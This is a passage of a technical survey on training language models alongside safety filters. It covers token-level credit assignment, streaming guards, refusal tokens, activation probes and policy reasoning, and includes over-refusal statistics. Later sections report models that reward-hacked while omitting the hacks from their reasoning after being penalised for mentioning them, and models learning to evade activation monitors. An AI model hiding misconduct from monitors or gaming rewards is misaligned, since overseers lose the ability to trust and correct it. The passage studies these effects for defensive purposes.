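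Some classifiers rarely give intermediate scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before its verdict and gives 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. With this guard, almost every response would get the full bonus of 0.5, so the bonus would have almost no effect on training with GRPO.

Borderline responses can also go to a person or a stronger model for review, which leaves the policy unchanged. *UniGuard* (2026) tested this with a small guard that decides automatically only when its confidence is high enough. This approach also depends on calibration. Without a training term that improved its calibration, the guard was accurate on the cases it decided itself but would have sent most cases to review.

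### Changing the filter later

A model trained with Boundary Guidance should still work well after a small change to the threshold. If a developer moves τ from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.7, responses that score 0.05 and 0.95 get the same verdicts, while one that scores 0.45 may not. Retraining or replacing the classifier is riskier, because the new one might pass a harmful draft that the old one scored at 0.95. Ball and Haupt raise the question of a changed filter but do not test it.

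Their experiment also tests only half of the joint optimisation they recommend, because it changed the model but kept Llama Guard 2 fixed. For the other half, they suggest filters that weigh a response's usefulness against its risk. In the value model with λ = 0.5, such a filter would block a response worth 0.25 to the user at a score of 0.5, but would deliver one worth 0.7 until its score reached 0.8.

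*SafeEvolve* (2026) changes both an AI agent and its safeguards, which are a safety prompt and a set of written skills instead of a classifier. It revises the safeguards using records of the agent's completed tasks and trains the agent to work with the revised versions. With Qwen3-4B, the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo, a test of agents' resistance to malicious instructions, fell from 13.4% to 2.4%, and the agent's score for useful work rose from 44.3 to 60.8.

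*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) alternated between training a policy and training the model that writes the criteria for judging it. After the policy had changed, further training the evaluator on the old policy's responses could make it worse, while training on the new policy's responses gave larger gains. A safety team that retrains a classifier filter after Boundary Guidance would probably also need fresh labels for what the model now writes, including the confident mistakes that the old filter let through.

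## Dividing a verdict on the whole response among its tokens

A classifier that judges complete responses gives one verdict on hundreds of tokens, often because of a single sentence, and GRPO applies that verdict to every token. Suppose the classifier flags a 200-token answer because of one unsafe sentence, tokens 101 to 115. If the other seven answers in the group pass and earn equal rewards, all 200 tokens get the advantage of about −2.6 calculated earlier, including the 185 harmless ones.

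Tokens with the same advantage change by different amounts, depending on how probable the policy thought they were. If the policy gave a token probability p, the objective's gradient with respect to that token's logit is the advantage times (1 − p). With an advantage of −2.6, the gradient is −0.026 for a token with probability 0.99 and −1.82 for one with probability 0.3. GRPO therefore barely changes predictable words, but it penalises the less predictable choices that give the answer its content more strongly, whether or not they relate to the harm.

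When a response earns several rewards, training can make its unsafe part more likely. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. The other rewards outweigh the penalty for the error, so training reinforces the whole query, including the wrong column. Training could reinforce an unsafe sentence in a very helpful answer in the same way.

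### What averaging corrects

Averaged over many samples, the whole-response update assigns blame correctly. If one unsafe sentence is enough to get the response flagged, no token after it can change the verdict. Every possible next token then has the same expected advantage, so their updates cancel on average. A token before the unsafe sentence has a nonzero average update only if choosing it changes the chance of a later violation, as an opening such as "Sure, here are the steps" may well do.

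The cancellation takes a lot of data. Suppose an answer consists of 200 independent binary choices with even odds, each controlled by its own logit. One choice determines whether the answer is safe, the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and the baseline is 0.5. Each sample then pushes that choice's logit by 0.25 in the right direction and each of the other 199 by 0.25 in a random direction. After averaging eight samples, the combined random movement is still about five times as large as the useful movement.

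Making the two equal takes 199 samples. With 2,000 choices it takes 1,999, and each sample is ten times as long, so the policy has to generate about a hundred times as many tokens. A real network shares parameters between tokens, which could make the problem milder or worse. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) describes the same dilution in programming, where a few security-critical tokens contribute a negligible part of the signal when the whole program shares one reward.

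### Blame where the expected reward falls

A sudden fall in the reward that PPO's value function predicts indicates where a response went wrong. Let Vₜ be the prediction just before token t, and rₜ the reward for that token, which is usually zero until the last one. The change at token t is

δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

with V set to zero after the last token. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the changes from token t onwards and gives later ones less weight:

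Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here λ is a setting between 0 and 1. (The full formula also has a discount factor, which RLHF code usually sets to 1.) The table follows a flagged answer, treating each sentence as one step. A safe answer gets a reward of 1 and a flagged answer gets 0. The last column shows the GRPO advantage, without the division by the standard deviation, if the group's mean reward is 0.8.

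| Sentence | Prediction before it | Change δ | GAE, λ = 0.5 | GAE, λ = 1 | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | 0.80 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Background | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.42 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Unsafe sentence | 0.70 | −0.60 | −0.64 | −0.70 | −0.80 |
| Further detail | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.80 |
| Closing | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.80 |

With λ = 1, each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction. The sentences after the violation get little of the blame because the prediction had already fallen, but the earlier ones still get all of it. A lower λ concentrates the blame on the unsafe sentence, and with λ = 0 each sentence gets only its own δ.

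A low λ works well only if the value function is accurate. If the function did not lower its prediction after the unsafe sentence and kept predicting 0.70 until the end, λ = 0 would assign the whole drop of 0.70 to the harmless closing sentence. With λ = 1, the same error adds noise but no bias, because the prediction serves only as a baseline.

A common setting is λ = 0.95 per token, which halves the weight of a later change in predicted reward about every 14 tokens. An opening phrase 100 tokens before the violation gets only 0.6% of the blame for it, unless the value function lowered its prediction at the opening. The value function learns from the same whole-response verdicts, so it also needs many samples to identify where rewards fall.

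### Classifiers that judge each token

A streaming classifier can locate a violation without learning from the policy's rewards. The Qwen Team's Stream Qwen3Guard reads the response as the model writes it and estimates after each token whether the text has become unsafe or controversial. To avoid false alarms, it flags a response only after judging the text unsafe or controversial at two consecutive tokens.

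The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic method for finding where each unsafe response in the training data for its token-level classifier first became unsafe. For each token, several language models continue the response from that point, and the full-response version of Qwen3Guard judges the continuations. If it rates at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, a larger Qwen model judges only the text so far. The first token to fail both tests, and every token after it, gets the response's label.

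The share of unsafe continuations is close to a value estimate, though it comes from other models, not the policy under training. The larger model's check removes part of that information to keep the filter from blocking harmless phrases that mostly lead to unsafe continuations. In training, however, such a phrase may warrant part of the penalty. Stream Qwen3Guard's labels mark where the harm appears, which can be much later than the choice that made it likely.

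In a test on 813 responses, the first token the classifier flagged fell within the first unsafe sentence marked by human annotators about 86% of the time. The annotators marked sentences because people seldom agree on the exact token. On 569 samples that included a model's reasoning, which is less orderly, the classifier detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. It was only slightly less accurate on whole responses than the version that reads the complete text. On English responses, the 8B classifier had an average F1 score of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the 8B full-text version.

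Early verdicts are less certain because the next words can change the meaning. *FreoStream* gives the example of a guard that stops a passage about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose". In its method, when the guard flags a token, a verifier predicts a summary of the rest of the response, reasons about it and gives its own verdict. Generation stops only if both classify the text as unsafe. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, this cut the average over-refusal rate from 28.7% to 7.2%. The average success rate of jailbreak attacks rose from 12.0% to 12.5%.

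During training, the policy can finish the response before the code assigns any reward, so nobody has to predict the rest. A team can take the verdict from a classifier that reads the full text and use the streaming scores only to locate the problem.

The obvious token-level reward, a fixed penalty for every flagged token, would let the policy reduce its penalty by putting the harmful part last. Stream Qwen3Guard learned to label everything after a violation as unsafe, so a violation at token 101 of a 200-token answer would incur 100 penalties, while the same violation at token 190 would incur 11.

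Rewarding changes in the score avoids this. Let cₜ be the classifier's estimate, after token t, that the response is unsafe, and let token t earn −(cₜ − cₜ₋₁). Adding up the rewards from token t to the last token T leaves

cₜ₋₁ − c_T

The second part is an ordinary penalty for the final score. The first depends only on text written before token t, so it works as a baseline and doesn't change the average update, even if the early scores are unreliable. Suppose the score jumps from 0.05 to 0.70 at "overdose" and returns to 0.05 when the passage turns out to be about prevention. "Overdose" then gets a total of zero, whereas a fixed penalty would have punished it. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) cites an earlier method, RED, that divides an ordinary reward model's score using the same kind of differences.

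This holds only if each token's credit includes all later changes. Giving a token just its own change would bring back the problem of λ = 0, and the classifier's early mistakes would affect what the policy learns.

### When the filter stops a response midway

If a streaming filter cuts off an answer at token 110, developers have to choose how the training code values the missing part. The code can treat the cut as the end of the response and assign a penalty, or treat it as a truncation and use the value function's prediction for what would have followed. Control researchers make the same choice when a time limit interrupts a task.

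The table shows the change δ at the last token before the cut for two responses, one with a predicted reward of 3 and one with a predicted reward of −2. Both values of δ assume that the value function's prediction doesn't change at that token.

| Treatment of the cut | Expected reward 3 | Expected reward −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of response, no penalty | −3 | +2 |
| End of response, penalty of 10 | −13 | −8 |
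| Truncation | 0 | 0 |

Ending a response without a penalty when it triggers the filter is risky if rewards can be negative. The cut response earns 0, so a policy whose expected reward for finishing is −2 does better by triggering the filter. The penalty has to make the reward for a cut response lower than any expected reward for finishing.

Treating the filter's cut as a truncation removes the penalty for the violation, unless the value function has learned to predict a low reward there. It may never learn this if the filter always stops responses at that point, because the training data then contain no finished examples and the value function has to extrapolate from other texts. A value function trained on helpfulness might predict a high reward, which would reinforce the unsafe draft.

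Treating a cut as truncation makes sense when its cause is unrelated to the content, as with a length limit. A safety filter that will also run in deployment ends the response there too, so treating the cut as an ending with a penalty is more accurate. The penalty also has to account for the text that users saw before the cut.

GRPO has no value function to estimate the reward a response would have received if the filter had not cut it off. A team using GRPO could give the cut response a fixed reward, leave it out of the update, or turn the filter off and sample several continuations from the policy. The average reward of those continuations would estimate the missing reward, but sampling them would generate more unsafe text during training.

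### Experiments with token-level safety rewards

Few experiments have trained language models with safety rewards for individual tokens or passages, and most of them cover special cases. One reason is that labels for single tokens are scarce, since most preference datasets compare complete responses (*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*, 2025).

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* adds a positive reward for tokens that belong to secure coding patterns and keeps a reward for the whole program to penalise vulnerabilities. It argues that this teaches local security patterns much better than a single reward does. Code suits this method better than prose because secure patterns often have a recognisable form.

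*Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) chooses tokens by position. It trains diffusion language models with a reward on tokens 20 to 60 of a response. The reward favours prepared refusals over harmful continuations, so the model should still stop soon after the opening words if an attacker controls them. The method doesn't try to locate the violation, so it can't treat the harmless parts of a mixed answer differently from the harmful ones.

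*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) trained a streaming monitor on 29,000 prompt–response pairs with fine-grained harm labels, then used the monitor to label data for safety training. Training on those labels produced a higher harmlessness score than direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

In *Robust Critics*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) compared ways of dividing a safety reward among tokens. Rewarding each token for its effect on a harm detector's score worked better than dividing the reward evenly or with a decay. This result supports locating harm by changes in a score. It doesn't show that a policy trained this way would be safer, because they trained only critics, which choose among a model's candidate replies, and left the model itself unchanged.

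Kim and Kumar's SEAR is closer to ordinary RLHF, but it splits a response into only two parts, the reasoning and the answer, and gives each its own reward from the start.

Other methods find the relevant tokens without token labels, but their tests did not cover safety. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) learns token-level credit from ordinary preference data and tests it on mathematics, reading comprehension and instruction-following. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* runs the finished response through the policy model twice, with and without the information used to check one of the rewards. The tokens whose predicted probabilities change most get most of that reward's advantage. A safety team could try the same comparison with and without its written safety policy in the prompt.

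### How pressure on the answer changes the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Let z be the reasoning and y the answer. The probability of the whole text splits into two parts:

log π(z, y | x) = log π(z | x) + log π(y | x, z)

A single advantage multiplies the gradients of both the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens, so a classifier that reads only the answer still affects the reasoning. Suppose half of a model's reasoning openly discusses how to meet a harmful request. The classifier flags 60% of the answers that follow this open discussion and 20% of the answers that follow other reasoning. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for being flagged, the average rewards are 0.4 and 0.8, and the expected pushes are −0.1 on the open discussion and +0.1 on the other reasoning.

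Some of that change is desirable, because a plan to comply leads to unsafe answers. But the reward is the same whether the model has stopped planning harm or has only stopped writing the plan down. Leaving the reasoning tokens out of the update doesn't fully separate the reasoning from the answer, because the same parameters produce both. Drori and colleagues reported at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, that training against a monitor that sees only a model's output can also make its reasoning less revealing.

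Penalising the reasoning directly puts more pressure on it. The Qwen Team did this deliberately, with safety rewards that also judged the reasoning. Google did it by accident when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

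Over that run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the hacks it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it discussed openly fell by only about 10%. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

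In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the change in wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because reward training can produce hacking without such a penalty. Google cites the case to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

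Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these accidents make it harder to judge how current models behave, because misleading reasoning can make deliberate misconduct look unintended. If a developer uses an affected model's reasoning as early training data for later models, those models may also learn to leave out the same things.

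## Building the filter into the model

Developers can also build the filter into the model by training it on the filter's decisions, giving it a special token for refusing, attaching small classifiers to its activations, or teaching it to reason about a written safety policy. When the model writes the safe reply, the policy gradient needs no correction. Most of these designs have made models safer in tests. But in the two direct comparisons with a separate filter, the separate filter did better in one, and using both worked best in the other.

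### Training the model to imitate the filter

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) called the simplest design "baked-in" safety. The researchers worked on BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter Facebook chatbot that learned from human conversations, without reinforcement learning. Each training example paired a conversation so far with a human reply. If a safety classifier flagged the last message or the reply, the researchers replaced the reply with a stock one that changed the subject, for instance to paddleboarding. They then trained the model on the altered data in the usual way, by raising the probability of each target reply. The trained model ran without the classifier.

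Deleting the flagged examples, though simpler, would have left the model with no training in how to answer offensive messages, and models trained that way often copied what the user had written.

The researchers tested the result on 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke unsafe replies. Human judges then rated each system's next reply.

| System | Replies judged acceptable |
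| --- | --- |
| Original model | 55.0% |
| Baked-in safety, trained from scratch | 68.3% |
| Baked-in safety, added by fine-tuning | 75.6% |
| Original model with the same classifier as a separate filter | 87.2% |
| Original model with a filter trained on similar attacks | 94.4% |

The classifier scored 87.2% as a separate filter, and the model fine-tuned to imitate it scored 11.6 points lower. One likely reason is that a separate filter reads the finished reply, while the fine-tuned model has to decide whether to give the stock reply before it has written anything.

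The amount of altered data in the training mix controlled how often the model changed the subject. The version that the judges rated changed the subject in 66.1% of Reddit conversations, and an automatic classifier flagged only 0.9% of its replies. The 66.1% rate is probably excessive, since deleting every flagged example removed only about 30% of the Reddit training data. In ordinary conversations written by crowdworkers, the model almost never changed the subject.

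BlenderBot 3x, a later version, addressed this overuse. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, first added one stock reply as the target for unsafe conversations. They then varied its wording so that it mentioned the topic. Finally, they added safe conversations in which the stock reply was the wrong answer, and used a loss that lowers the probability of such replies. The table shows results for models with 3 billion parameters. A reward model judged the quality of the replies.

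| Added training examples | Good replies | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| Unsafe replies to avoid | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| One stock reply | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| Varied stock replies | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| Varied stock replies, and when not to use them | 90.4% | 99.6% |

When the model was trained with a single stock reply, it gave that reply almost everywhere, which made it safe but nearly useless. Adding examples of when not to use the reply restored quality without reducing safety. Training only on examples of replies to avoid worked badly because it didn't teach the model what to say instead, and the model's messages often became incoherent.

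The safety figures are probably too high because the classifier that scored the replies had also picked out the unsafe training examples. A model that learned the classifier's mistakes would not be marked down for them. Xu and colleagues kept a separate safety classifier on top of the deployed model.

Baked-in safety uses the filter's reply as a demonstration for the model to imitate, unlike accidental relabelling. When done before RLHF, it teaches the policy to produce refusals itself, which a reward can then reinforce.

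### A token for refusing

*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) made refusal an explicit decision by adding two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for refusing and one for responding. During fine-tuning, every response began with the token that matched it, so the model learned to predict which kind of response should follow and then to write it.

A developer sets a threshold T, and at run time the system starts its response with the refuse token whenever that token's probability exceeds T. For example, a model might give the token a probability of 0.80 for a dangerous request, 0.30 for an ambiguous one and 0.12 for a harmless one that sounds dangerous.

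| Rule | Dangerous | Ambiguous | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | Refuses 80% of the time | Refuses 30% of the time | Refuses 12% of the time |
| T = 0.5 | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| T = 0.2 | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| T = 0.1 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The developer can change the refusal rate without retraining by moving the threshold, but this doesn't change how the model ranks requests. If the model gives a harmless request a higher score than a dangerous one, no threshold will separate them correctly.

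Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and tested it on 1,000 requests that it should refuse and 379 that it should answer. Most of the refusals were unrelated to safety and covered things like incomplete questions or requests for the model's personal feelings. Even with ordinary sampling, adding the tokens to the training data raised the F1 score for refusals from 0.918 to 0.940 and cut wrongful refusals from 18.2% to 13.3%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised wrongful refusals to 22.8%.

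A version with a separate refuse token for each of five categories allowed finer adjustment. Setting a threshold of 0.1 on two categories raised refusals from 85.2% to 90.1% in one and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the other, while wrongful refusals increased only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

The token doesn't guarantee a matching response. After a refuse token, the judge classified 29 of 1,048 responses as answers, many of them disclaimers followed by useful information. After a respond token, it classified 46 of 323 as refusals. Predicted and actual refusal rates differed by an average of 27 percentage points, or 23 after a simple rescaling, so the token probabilities need checking before anyone treats them as refusal rates.

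The threshold should be off during reinforcement learning, because leaving it on gives the choice to refuse no useful gradient, just as a hard filter does. With ordinary sampling, that choice is a single token, and its log-probability enters the update like any other token's.

The token comes before the answer, so it can reflect only the request. It can't catch a harmful detail that appears halfway through a response to an innocent question. Jain and colleagues also warn that a user who can insert the respond token could use it to avoid a refusal.

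### Classifiers that read the model's activations

A classifier attached to the model's activations can check the answer as the model writes it. It reuses what the model has already computed, so it can be much smaller than a classifier that has to process the text from scratch.

*HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses two such components and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The first, a set of small modules called activators, reads the activations for the text so far and estimates whether harmful content is being generated. If the estimate passes a threshold, the second component, a small transformer called the router, scores each token in the context of its neighbours. The system replaces tokens that score above a second threshold with a redaction mark and outputs the rest. The router was trained on harmful responses in which GPT-4o had marked the harmful passages.

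On Llama 3 8B, five kinds of attack succeeded 11.6% to 40.0% of the time against the model alone, and 0.9% to 6.8% of the time with HiddenGuard. The score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 41.0 to 39.6. Since the model's weights hadn't changed, wrongly redacted text may explain the loss. The attack tests didn't compare HiddenGuard with an ordinary text filter, so they don't show how much HiddenGuard gained from reading the activations.

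HiddenGuard is still a filter, even though it works inside the system. The user sees the redaction marks, but the model continues from its own unredacted text. In RLHF, the raw response would therefore differ from the one delivered to the user.

Anthropic's system uses the model's activations to decide which conversations to examine more closely. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of all layers. For a 27-billion-parameter model, they estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

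The training data had one label per exchange, which creates the same problem as a single reward for a long response. An ordinary loss would penalise the probe for calling the harmless opening of a harmful exchange harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the loss at each position in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the smoothed score and τ is a temperature. With τ = 1, a position that scores 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one that scores −4. The loss thus falls mainly on the passage that looks most harmful, which in a harmless exchange is the worst false alarm.

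In the finished system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines the two:

z = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so the exchange would pass with a cutoff of zero. The full system needs about one-eighth as much computation as an earlier two-stage system without probes.

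Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious vulnerability. The earlier two-stage system had five in 569,000 attempts, which is equivalent to fewer than two in 198,000. These counts of vulnerabilities are too small to show that the probe made the system more robust, but they do suggest that using much less computation didn't make it much weaker.

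A separate test on about 7,000 recorded attacks gives better evidence for combining the probe with the Haiku classifier. Together they missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of text classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other, although all of them were trained on similar data. On its own, however, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

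A probe fits one version of a model. Further training changes the activations, so the developer has to check the probe again and probably retrain it. If the training also passes gradients through the probe, the model can learn to evade it, as happened in the experiments on activation monitors.

### Distilling a filter into a robot's policy

The most complete attempt to replace a filter comes from robotics. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of robots to cross a shared space without collisions, using a central filter that they aimed to remove once the robots were trained to operate without it. During training, the filter read every robot's position and proposed command, then changed the commands as little as possible to keep the robots apart. Its workload grew with the square of the number of robots. For 20 robots,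 it took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, while each robot's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds.

The first of two obstacles was aliasing, which made algorithms that learned the value of the raw commands rate unsafe ones too highly. An agent trained using Soft Actor-Critic with the filter in place collided in 98.3% of episodes after the researchers removed the filter.

Gadipudi and colleagues therefore recorded the command that each robot actually executed. They used implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates values only for commands in the data. The policy then learned to imitate the executed commands, with a weight that grows exponentially with each command's advantage. The weights are always positive, so this form of relabelling never pushes the policy away from a safe command.

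The second obstacle was missing data. A filter that prevents collisions also prevents near-collisions, so the training data contained few examples of how to respond to one. The researchers made up such situations, for example with robots close to an obstacle and moving towards it. They used the filter to compute a safe command for each situation and trained the policy to copy it. No robot had to execute these commands, and no gradient passed through the filter, unlike in the projection layers described earlier.

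They also proved a limit on how far a robot can enter its safety margin when the policy copies the filter imperfectly. Let h be the robot's distance from the edge of the margin and ρ the margin's width. The filter allows h to shrink at a rate of at most αh, where α is a constant. If the policy exceeds this rate by no more than ν at any step, then h never falls below −ν/α, however long the robot runs. A collision requires h to fall below −ρ, so none can happen while ν stays below αρ. With α = 2 per second and a margin of 0.1 metres, the policy can approach up to 0.2 metres per second too fast without hitting anything.

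The proof covers robots that set their velocity directly. For robots that set their acceleration, the time between commands adds an error that can use up most of the margin, so the researchers relied on tests. They trained policies for these robots with three robots and four obstacles, then removed the filter. They also tested the same policies with 16 robots and two obstacles.

| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
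| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft Actor-Critic behind the filter | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning from executed commands | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Copying the filter in made-up situations | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |
| Soft Actor-Critic and copying | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning and copying | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |

(Collisions are the share of episodes with at least one, and goals are the share of robots that arrived.)

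Learning from executed commands removed most collisions in familiar situations, but copying the filter made the policy safe in unfamiliar ones too. When the policy copied the filter, the choice of learning algorithm mattered much less. With 16 robots, copying alone was the safest option, though fewer robots reached their goals.

Across six simulated settings with one or three robots, policies that sensed only nearby objects ran 1,800 episodes without the filter and had no collisions. A comparison method, which trained with the filter and adjusted the reward, had collisions in up to 44% of episodes in the same settings. Policies that saw the whole scene had collisions in 7% to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles. In tests with three to five small drones, every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

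For language models, the nearest equivalent is baked-in safety with better data. A team would write or generate prompts near the boundary between safe and unsafe, collect a safe response to each and fine-tune the policy on the results. BlenderBot's training data contained whatever people had happened to say, which may explain some of its failures under attack. The robots' filter supplied the nearest safe command, but a chat filter usually supplies a stock refusal, so somebody would have to write better answers. The proof has no equivalent for language models because it depends on physical distance.

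### Training a model to reason about a policy

A written policy gives a model more to learn from than a filter's verdicts. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 to teach models to apply such a policy. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how to build the training data. A capable reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant policies, then writes its reasoning and a response. A reward model filters out the poor examples, and the rest become fine-tuning data.

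*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) calls this context distillation, which means training a model to behave as if the instructions were in its prompt. Reinforcement learning follows the fine-tuning. At run time, the model recalls the relevant rules and reasons about them before answering, so prompts don't need to include a long policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) credits the original method with fewer successful jailbreaks and fewer unjustified refusals.

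Tests of later methods on open models are less encouraging. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) applied six of these methods to four reasoning models and measured how often each model complied with 2,500 difficult harmful prompts and how often it refused 2,885 harmless ones. The table shows results for four of the methods on two of the models.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, harmful answered | Qwen3-8B, harmless refused | GPT-OSS-20B, harmful answered | GPT-OSS-20B, harmless refused |
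| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |

STAR-1 fine-tunes on about 1,000 examples of policy-based reasoning. SafeKey adds a training objective that encourages a key sentence about safety. ThinkSafe uses safe reasoning that the model itself wrote. RAPO rewards the model for matching the amount of safety analysis to the prompt's risk.

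None of the 24 combinations of method and model reduced both harmful answers and wrongful refusals. On Qwen3-8B, RAPO cut harmful answers by 52 percentage points but raised wrongful refusals by 29 points, a trade some developers would accept. On GPT-OSS-20B, RAPO raised both rates.

The written reasoning also had less influence than it appeared to. Before any of these methods were applied, a linear probe on the activations at the first reasoning token could predict whether each of the four models would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. Once the researchers fixed the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations seldom changed the outcome. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning samples switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the final response.

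An early decision can still be a good one, since many requests are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Turning the reasoning off is a better test of its value. This changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model handled both harmful and harmless prompts better with reasoning than without it. All four models were moderate in size, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

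*Self-Guard* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for some of the same methods. With STAR-1, attacks from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded against Qwen3-8B 13.0% of the time, down from 40.3%. The model's score on XSTest, an over-refusal test where higher is better, rose from 0.831 to 0.884. The two studies used different prompts, judges and measures, and a method can look balanced on one set of harmless prompts but overcautious on another.

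On the smaller Qwen3-4B, a simple reminder to be responsible, placed before and after the user's message, cut harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 40.8% to 12.0%. It also gave the best XSTest score of any method, 0.925. STAR-1 reduced harmful answers further, to 1.5%, but had a lower XSTest score of 0.852. A team should therefore compare any training method with a good prompt as well as with the untreated model.

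### Separate and built-in filters compared

The designs differ in what they cost to run and how a developer can change them.

| Design | Raw and delivered text | Extra cost at run time | Changing the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baked-in replies | Same | None | Relabel the data and retrain the model |
| Refusal token | Same, unless a threshold overrides sampling | One token | Adjust the threshold, or retrain for new rules |
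| Activation classifier | Different when it blocks or redacts | Very small for a linear probe | Retrain the classifier, and check it after each model update |
| Reasoning about a policy | Same | The reasoning tokens | Rewrite the policy, generate new examples and retrain |
| Separate text classifier | Different when it blocks | 23% for Anthropic's first version | Retrain or replace the classifier |

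Even the designs that keep the raw and delivered text the same don't protect built-in refusals from later training. If the reward in RLHF favours unsafe answers, the policy gradient can remove a refusal as easily as any other learned behaviour, so the reward still has to penalise unsafe answers.

Over-refusal seems to depend more on the training examples than on the design. BlenderBot 3x needed safe conversations in its training data to stop it from repeating its stock reply. In Jain and colleagues' experiments without refusal tokens, adding harmless requests that resembled ones the model should refuse cut wrongful refusals from 31.8% to 18.2%. A separate classifier needs such examples too, but a team can correct it without risking the model's other abilities, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier.

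The best argument for a separate filter is that it can catch unsafe answers the model fails to avoid. If a model gives an unsafe answer to 10% of attacks and an independent filter misses 10% of unsafe answers, 1% of attacks succeed. If the filter misses all of the model's unsafe answers, 10% succeed. A model trained on a filter's classifications will tend to give unsafe answers that the filter also misses, so keeping that filter after training adds less protection than using a different one would.

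A second, different classifier can catch replies that the first one misses, as Xu and colleagues found in 2020. The original chatbot gave unacceptable replies in 45% of the hostile conversations. The safety classifier alone reduced this to 12.8%, and a classifier for sensitive topics, such as politics and drugs, alone reduced it to 26.7%. Together they reduced it to 7.8%, close to the 7.6% expected if their misses were independent. The misses therefore overlapped little more than chance would predict, although 180 conversations are too few to determine the exact amount.

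A model's activations can contain evidence of harm even while the model complies, so a classifier that reads them doesn't necessarily fail when the model does. The best probe tested by Cunningham and colleagues missed only about 1.4% of recorded attacks that had drawn harmful responses from a model. Zheng and colleagues saw something similar in written reasoning, where models often wrote that a request was harmful and then answered it. An attack designed to change the activations could still defeat both the model and the classifier.

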